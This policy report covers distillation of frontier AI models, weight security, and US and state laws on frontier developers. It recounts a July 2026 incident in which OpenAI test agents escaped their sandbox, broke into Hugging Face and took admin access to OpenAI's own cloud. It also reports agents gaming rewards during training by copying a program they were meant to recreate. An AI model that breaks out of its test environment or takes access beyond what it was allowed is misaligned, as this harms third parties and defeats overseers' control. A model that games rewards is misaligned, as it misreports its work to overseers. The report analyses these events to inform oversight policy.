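Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the research, the failed experiments and the long training runs. Suppose a company collected 16 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. It would have 32 billion tokens of training material for $480,000, far less than the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4. The company would still have to train a capable base model before the answers were much use.

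The student is usually weaker than the teacher for several reasons. It is trained only on answers to the questions its developer asked, which cover a small part of what the teacher can do. Each answer also provides less information than a thief could get from the weights. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, but a customer normally sees only the one selected. Many developers also hide or summarise the model's reasoning, so the student is trained on solutions without all the steps that led to them. A smaller student may also lack the capacity for everything the teacher learned.

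A student model can still outperform its teacher on a narrow task, especially if its developer adds reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. But a company that depends on distillation has to wait for someone else to make the next advance, as the Shanghai researchers themselves warned.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A company that wants useful answers has good reason to discard the original's refusals, and distillation doesn't copy the classifiers around Claude, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The distilled model's developer can add its own safeguards, but Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks in government tests.

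### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
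| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools by agents |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. Counting exchanges may understate DeepSeek's benefit, because Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers and write out step-by-step reasoning, which are especially useful for training. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

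Anthropic based these claims on its own records, which outsiders cannot check, although it says other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. None of the three firms had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

In September three US security agencies also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies concluded that the six firms had taken billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

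China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless. A ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is ordinary, but the comparison is weak where a US company distils its own model. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in July. They told their US counterparts that they might act where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

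Some details in the US advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

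### How much distillation explains

How much Chinese companies depend on distillation matters for policy, because blocking it would slow them only to that extent. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's position is between these two. It says the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

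The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and again from 1 July, about 18 days in total before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so Fable 5's answers probably improved Kimi K3 late in its training and cannot account for most of that training. Moonshot may have relied more on older Claude models, which the agencies also list.

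Better evidence came in November, when distillation became more difficult. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month but missed the date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said new US limits on computing power could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and, the company says, matches much larger models. If that is true, Z.AI's engineers can make considerable progress in other ways.

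These accounts fit Amodei's estimate that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Blocking distillation completely might widen the gap by some months, but China would still have strong models.

### What companies and the government have done

Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the companies whose models are being copied have to do much of the defending themselves. They look for groups of accounts that send unusually many similar requests, and share what they find. A single request may look harmless, but an ordinary customer would be unlikely to send tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts.

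Companies have also limited what customers can see and change. In its newest models, Anthropic stops developers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's recorded reasoning because distillers used such edits, though it acknowledges that the edits also have legitimate uses. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says Google probably hid the reasoning of its Gemini models for a similar reason, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on seeing it. Outside safety researchers also lose access to reasoning that can show a model is cheating or planning something its user did not ask for.

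The US agencies recommended going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could make the copied data less useful, but a company will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A safety researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions looks much like a distiller, and might publish false results if the company secretly altered the answers. The company could avoid this by telling customers when their service is restricted, but that would also tell distillers that they had been caught.

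Even good detection can miss some distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Those people may be ordinary customers whose accounts show nothing suspicious, and the buyer never contacts the model's developer.

By mid-October the administration had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not passed by mid-November. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November on overseas data centres may do more to limit distillation in practice. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so a company with fewer chips can make less use of the answers it collects.

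### Whom the defences protect

Critics see a commercial motive in Washington's approach. Truth on the Market argues that restricting open models while tolerating weak security at American labs would shield those labs from the consequences of their failures and give them less reason to fix the problems. The article recommends policing the API instead, because a model's owner sees payments, new accounts and patterns of use long before any regulator can.

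This is a strong objection to banning Chinese models and a weaker one to measures against fraudulent accounts, because a lab that closes such accounts leaves its competitors free to train their own models. But the terms of use that Moonshot allegedly broke also restrict an honest American start-up that wants to build a competing model from Claude's answers. If Congress made breaking those terms a crime, a few large companies could decide who may compete with them. A narrower law could punish false identities and evasion of bans, and leave ordinary uses of a model's answers to contract law.

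Protecting weights from theft raises less of this difficulty, because a competitor has no legitimate claim to a copy of a closed model's files and the protection does not make the service worse for customers. But strict security costs money, and a large company can afford guards, isolated buildings and staff vetting more easily than a small one. Applying the strictest requirements only to models with dangerous abilities would spare most small developers.

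### Time for caution, or a reason to hurry

Supporters of tighter protection, such as Hansen (2026) in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argue that keeping US technology from foreign companies would give American developers longer to make their models safe. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and wants two more months to test a new model. If its security holds, it can run the tests and still be four months ahead. But if the rival steals the model on the first day, the lead is gone and a two-month pause would let the rival move ahead, so the developer has a stronger reason to skip the tests.

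But better security could also speed up the race. If a government expects its rival to steal any powerful model within weeks, being first gives it only a few weeks' advantage. If it expects the winner to keep the model to itself for a year, it has much more to gain by winning and much more to lose by coming second. Both governments have more reason to spend heavily and cut corners to finish first. The effect would be strongest if they believed that one model could give its owner a lasting military advantage.

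Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. Both depend on a secure lead, but they differ in what the leader does with it. A company with secure weights can pause, though it may not if it fears a domestic competitor. Anthropic, for example, could make its weights impossible to steal and still hurry if OpenAI were two months behind. Requiring both companies to complete the same tests would give them some of the time Hansen hopes for and reduce the pressure they put on each other.

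The case for protecting weights does not depend entirely on this argument. Thieves may include criminals who are not racing anyone, and stolen weights could spread to thousands of people who would use them without safeguards. Leaving weights easy to steal would be a dangerous way to calm a race between states.

### Where better protection stops helping

A company that reached SL5 would have a good chance of preventing the theft scenario, and would deny a rival state the quickest route to a frontier model. Measures against distillation would partly block a slower route. Neither SL5 security nor these measures would stop a state with its own chips and researchers from training a model in secret, or reveal that it was doing so.

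Protection against outsiders also does little about an AI agent already working inside the company. The agent may have permission to run the model, change code and start experiments, and it can do harm with those permissions without moving the weights. A limit on outgoing data would slow an agent copying its own weights to another computer as much as it would slow a human thief, but the company would need other controls to stop an agent from sabotaging an experiment or attacking someone else's network.

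Better protection can also concentrate power. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. The article added that the incentive to steal the weights had risen sharply. Stronger security would address the risk of theft, but the same few people would still control the model, and a government that required such security would still have to decide who checks what those people do with it.

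## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A company can keep its weights secure and still cause harm with the models it is testing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had published or stolen the models' weights. The incident is therefore good evidence that danger begins inside closed labs, and its timeline can help in examining which controls might have prevented it.

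### The models, the warnings and the disclosure

One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The other was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI (2026) first called this second model a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was an internal research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the classifiers that block such work in its public products.

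| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts staff to suspicious activity by agents; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion but does not know whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its own data |
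| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models publicly |

The dates from 8 July onwards come mainly from OpenAI's own investigation, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended. Its first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and told the public. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The company later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

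The intruders accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with the company's public models.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, a different one each time. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the access.

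### Open weights and the defence

A ban on open weights would not have prevented the intrusion, because both OpenAI models involved were closed. It could have made the response harder, because Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack after closed models refused. The analysis covered a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

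In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of this defence. That is a good argument against a blanket ban, though the ban would probably have done less harm in this case than Sherman suggests. Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only for analysing the attack, after other AI tools had detected it. Without the model, the company would probably have taken longer to understand the damage, but it might have stopped the intruders just as soon.

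Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face vetted access to a closed model with fewer restrictions.

People who want to restrict open weights can also cite the case. Until 21 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, there might have been no company to come forward. However, this concern is about future open-weight models and played no part in the July incident.

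### Export licences and data filters

An export licence would have made no difference either, because OpenAI was testing its own models on its own computers and American employees could have run the test.

It is harder to judge whether data filtering would have helped. A prototype that had learned less about computer security might have failed to get out. But Moonshot's filter had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a filter strict enough to prevent the escape might have removed abilities that OpenAI was trying to develop so that its models could help defenders find flaws.

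OpenAI's investigation also found a likely contributing cause that no filter would remove. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their permitted tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded as if it had succeeded. For this reason, Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, according to Mission Local.

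### Why a release test would have missed it

OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype, so it would never have reached a release test. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone through a voluntary government review before its wide release, but the July evaluation used it without the safeguards in the public version. A reviewer who approved that version would have learned little about how OpenAI's staff might run the model internally.

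Requiring release tests could make such incidents more likely, because testers often have to remove a model's safeguards and let it attempt attacks to find out how dangerous it is. Anthropic's three cases happened during tests of this kind. A law that requires more of these tests should also set conditions for running them, such as checking before each test that the environment cannot reach the internet.

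### What a duty to report would have changed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A state emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

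A broader law would not necessarily have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI named its models one day after it found the evidence, well within a 15-day deadline. A report would have been more useful after the alert of 27 June. If that alert had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and a 24-hour deadline on 28 June, ten days before the main attack began. Even the earlier report would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had recognised the alert as serious and an official had acted on the report.

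Incidents at other developers strengthen the case for a duty to report. Anthropic searched its records only after a competitor's disclosure, and most of its victims had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had not disclosed those intrusions, outsiders might never have learned of them. Meta has since disclosed a similar case, but KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean they have had no such incidents.

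OpenAI also controlled how much it told the public. According to Fortune (2026), other AI executives were asking for more detail three days after OpenAI named its models, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report on 26 August. That week Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, an order to hand over information. California's attorney general later did the same, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Delaware's Department of Justice also opened an investigation, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In Europe, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such inquiries can force a company to produce records it would prefer to keep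 private, but only after someone learns there is something to investigate.

### What outside evaluators could see

After the incident, OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they published a 91-page analysis. Forlini reports that they studied events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage.

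Their report therefore reveals much more about the agents than about the decision to let the evaluation continue. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the work but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

An evaluator already working inside OpenAI in June might have questioned the decision, but only if they had seen the alert, understood it better than the staff on call and had someone senior to take it to. Nobody can know whether that would have been enough, or whether SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have helped. The bill would have required annual outside audits, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident. An audit could have found that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, but it might have come at the wrong time of year or looked at a different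 project.

### A rule on internal testing

A rule on how developers run internal tests would address the failure more directly than the other controls. Suppose the law had required a developer to stop an evaluation whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, and to restart it only after someone outside the project had reviewed the evidence. OpenAI had evidence of such access in late May. If it had followed the rule then, or after the alert on 27 June, the evaluation would have stopped before the main attack.

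The timeline shows that OpenAI had warnings and time to act on them, but not whether the company would have obeyed a rule or whether the review would have found the problem. Staff under pressure to finish a test might have approved a restart after a quick repair. A regulator would need access to the company's alerts and decisions to find out.

OpenAI now supports a rule of this kind. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also says it now isolates its research systems better, monitors more of its training and evaluation runs, and has clearer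 rules about when staff should escalate a concern.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warns that the proposed rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because a new competitor would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. The danger is real, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and California could keep that limit. OpenAI says the new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This also supports a common rule, because a company that accepts such delays alone has a reason to relax its precautions once rivals start to catch up.

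### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI named its models, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the incident as a problem that the bill addresses. But *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) points out that the posted draft dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything.

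The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that each cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to cut off users and shut a model down. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

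The bill probably would not have applied to the incident that its sponsors cite. It covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. A court might still decide that the exemption ended when the models got out, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the evaluation was still running. Congress could settle the question by exempting only what happens inside the test environment.

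Even without the exemption, the Secretary would have had nobody to send an order to during the attack, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI had no trouble deactivating the prototype once it knew, but it lacked monitoring that alerted staff in time. The bill does not require companies to monitor their models during development. Defending the bill, Lieu told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He added that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

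The bill would be more useful if a model went wrong in public use, as Fable 5's critics feared in June. It would replace the improvised use of export law with a defined power and a route to appeal. A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider and receive an answer within five days, or it could go to a federal appeals court. A request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that critics worry an administration already in conflict with Anthropic could use the power as a political weapon. A time limit like the one in ARI's proposal would reduce that risk without delaying an emergency shutdown.

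Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before new members took their seats in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Six House members from both parties had proposed a separate bill requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. Such audits could examine how a company monitors its tests, which is closer to what went wrong in July.

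### How much one hacking test can prove

OpenAI had told its models to hack, reduced their refusals and given them some tasks that may have been impossible, with far more computing effort than its customers can buy. A sceptic could fairly argue that this is weak evidence about agents that write ordinary software. Anthropic's review partly supports this view, since it found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and a mistaken internet connection helped cause them. Neither company's disclosure shows how often agents misbehave in everyday work.

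Still, OpenAI had not told its models to leave the test environment or attack another company. Its investigation found that agents also learned to exploit their surroundings during training, including on a task that required them to recreate a program. Kwon and Casper found that companies often use models that comply with any request for their own research, so weak safeguards are not limited to hacking tests. The human failures also had little to do with the subject of the test. Staff saw a warning and let the work continue, and the company then took weeks to discover what its agents had done. The same could happen with an agent running experiments or maintaining a company's servers.

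Better evidence would come from counting incidents in ordinary development, including those a company stopped before they harmed anyone. Developers hold those records, and when OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, no law in force required a developer to disclose such an event publicly.

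## Laws aimed at developers in California, New York and the European Union

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on companies that build frontier models. New York had passed a similar law that had not yet taken effect, and the governor of Illinois had just signed another. In August the European Union gained the power to fine such companies. All of these laws regulate what developers do as well as what they release. But each has to define which developers and models it covers, and a poor definition can leave out the most dangerous ones.

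### Why regulate the company

A law on AI can apply to a use, such as screening job applicants. It can also apply to a model because of some property, such as the size of its training run, or to a company because of its size or spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that laws on frontier AI should mainly take the company-based approach. Ball later joined the White House's science office and then OpenAI.

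They object that laws regulating uses burden a huge number of ordinary businesses and still miss the worst dangers. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. A business might have had to write an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. A model that learns to deceive people probably does so during training. Its customers could not easily detect the problem, and some of them might be its victims.

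Regulating models one at a time also leaves gaps. Suppose a developer has a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be. Other risks come from the developer's conduct rather than a model's properties. A developer might fail to vet new staff, let a rival steal a training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a reckless experiment.

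Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A bank's mistake can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug maker's later actions do not usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. An AI service is more like the financial product, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it.

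Lawmakers also don't have to define a "new" model if the law supervises the company. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, and a law that required a safety report for every small change would be unworkable. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

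The sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company would struggle to stay below the limit by splitting into smaller firms, because courts can already treat related firms as one and there are so few frontier developers that a split would be obvious.

A more serious weakness, which Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that a law aimed at the largest developers will miss smaller ones if dangerous abilities spread to many of them. They admit that they have no very good answer. Restricting who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend investing heavily in defences instead. The weakness matters more now that anyone with powerful enough servers can run Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier.

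The paper also leaves open what a covered company should have to do. The options range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

### What a compute threshold misses

Most laws on frontier models still use a compute threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this once worked well because a model's errors in predicting text fell steadily as developers added computation and data in pre-training. A regulator who knew the size of a training run could therefore roughly predict the model's capabilities.

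Reinforcement learning weakened the connection between the computation used to train a model and the model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by this method to reason before answering. It was much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at programming, although OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's failed bill SB 1047. A regulator can add the computation used for reinforcement learning to the total, but if an operation in reinforcement learning improves the model more than one in pre-training, the total is a worse guide to ability.

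Models like o1 also perform better when they have longer to think. Suppose two companies have the same model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. One gives it a minute to answer each question, and the other runs a thousand copies together for a day. The second company could solve much harder problems, but a threshold based on training compute would treat both companies alike.

A new method might need little computation of either kind. If researchers found a design ten times as efficient, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 2 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous. Legislators could lower the threshold to include it, but the law would then also cover many older and weaker models. The problem could grow quickly if AI agents start finding such designs.

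Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer might use 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for it with an older model. The total is above 10²⁶ only if the operations used to generate the problems count. It is similarly unclear whether failed training runs count. If two states counted differently, a model could fall under the law in only one of them, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the limit.

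Thresholds have survived because the alternatives are also poor. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no technical property that predicts danger better. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a company could avoid it by not testing for them. Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs. But his objection holds even if pre-training still works, because a threshold becomes less accurate whenever a large part of a model's ability comes from something other than pre-training.

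### Whom California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, bases developers' duties on the computation used to train their models and on their revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

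Spending is a better measure of danger than revenue, though revenue is easy to check. A start-up with $3 billion from investors but no product or revenue could meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test. California would require it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any frontier model it released, but not to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from internal use.

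The test for companies also does less than it could to correct the weakness of compute thresholds, because the main duties cover only a company's frontier models. If a large developer used an efficient new method to build a dangerous model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its safety framework would not have to cover that model, and reporting an incident would be voluntary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

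### What large developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

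These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

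The definition also sets the law's baseline for marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend providing dangerous information by showing that a textbook contains it, but not by showing that a rival's model provides it. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other models could find the same software flaws, would be weaker under a rule like this.

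### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 also applies before release. The framework must describe how the company reviews a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies submit these summaries confidentially through an online portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

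An official could therefore learn about a dangerous model the public has never heard of. But the summary covers only what the company chose to assess, and the law gives the Office no power to inspect the model or the company's logs. If OpenAI's staff had underestimated the warnings of June 2026, the company's summary could have understated them too.

The 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident" starts when the developer discovers it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Most kinds of incident count only once they have caused serious harm. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only once it had led to death or injury, which might be months later.

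Reports of deception by a model could provide an earlier warning. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Employees may notice problems that their company does not report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger that they have reasonable cause to believe exists. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must give them monthly updates on the investigation.

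This protection is broader than the duty to report incidents because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model the company builds, including those below the compute threshold. But it applies to a narrow group of people, so an engineer who discovered a dangerous experiment while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The state attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking a promise in the developer's own framework. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about an hour, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

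### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that this version would have let the attorney general seek fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

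Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments cut the largest fines by 90%. They also replaced the spending test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This change brought the law closer to California's but made it easier for a well-funded company with little revenue to avoid the main duties.

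New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same $500 million limit and the same definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident as SB 53, but it gives developers much less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they can't delay the deadline by prolonging their investigation. If the OpenAI alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, the company would have had to report it by 30 June, eight days before the main attack. But California officials said the incident did not meet the definition that the two laws share, so the shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

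The third state law is the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and safety frameworks become mandatory in 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

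| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
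| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the Illinois reporting deadlines, audits and whistleblower protections. An engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and requires that the auditor be able to read the unredacted version of any document published with redactions.

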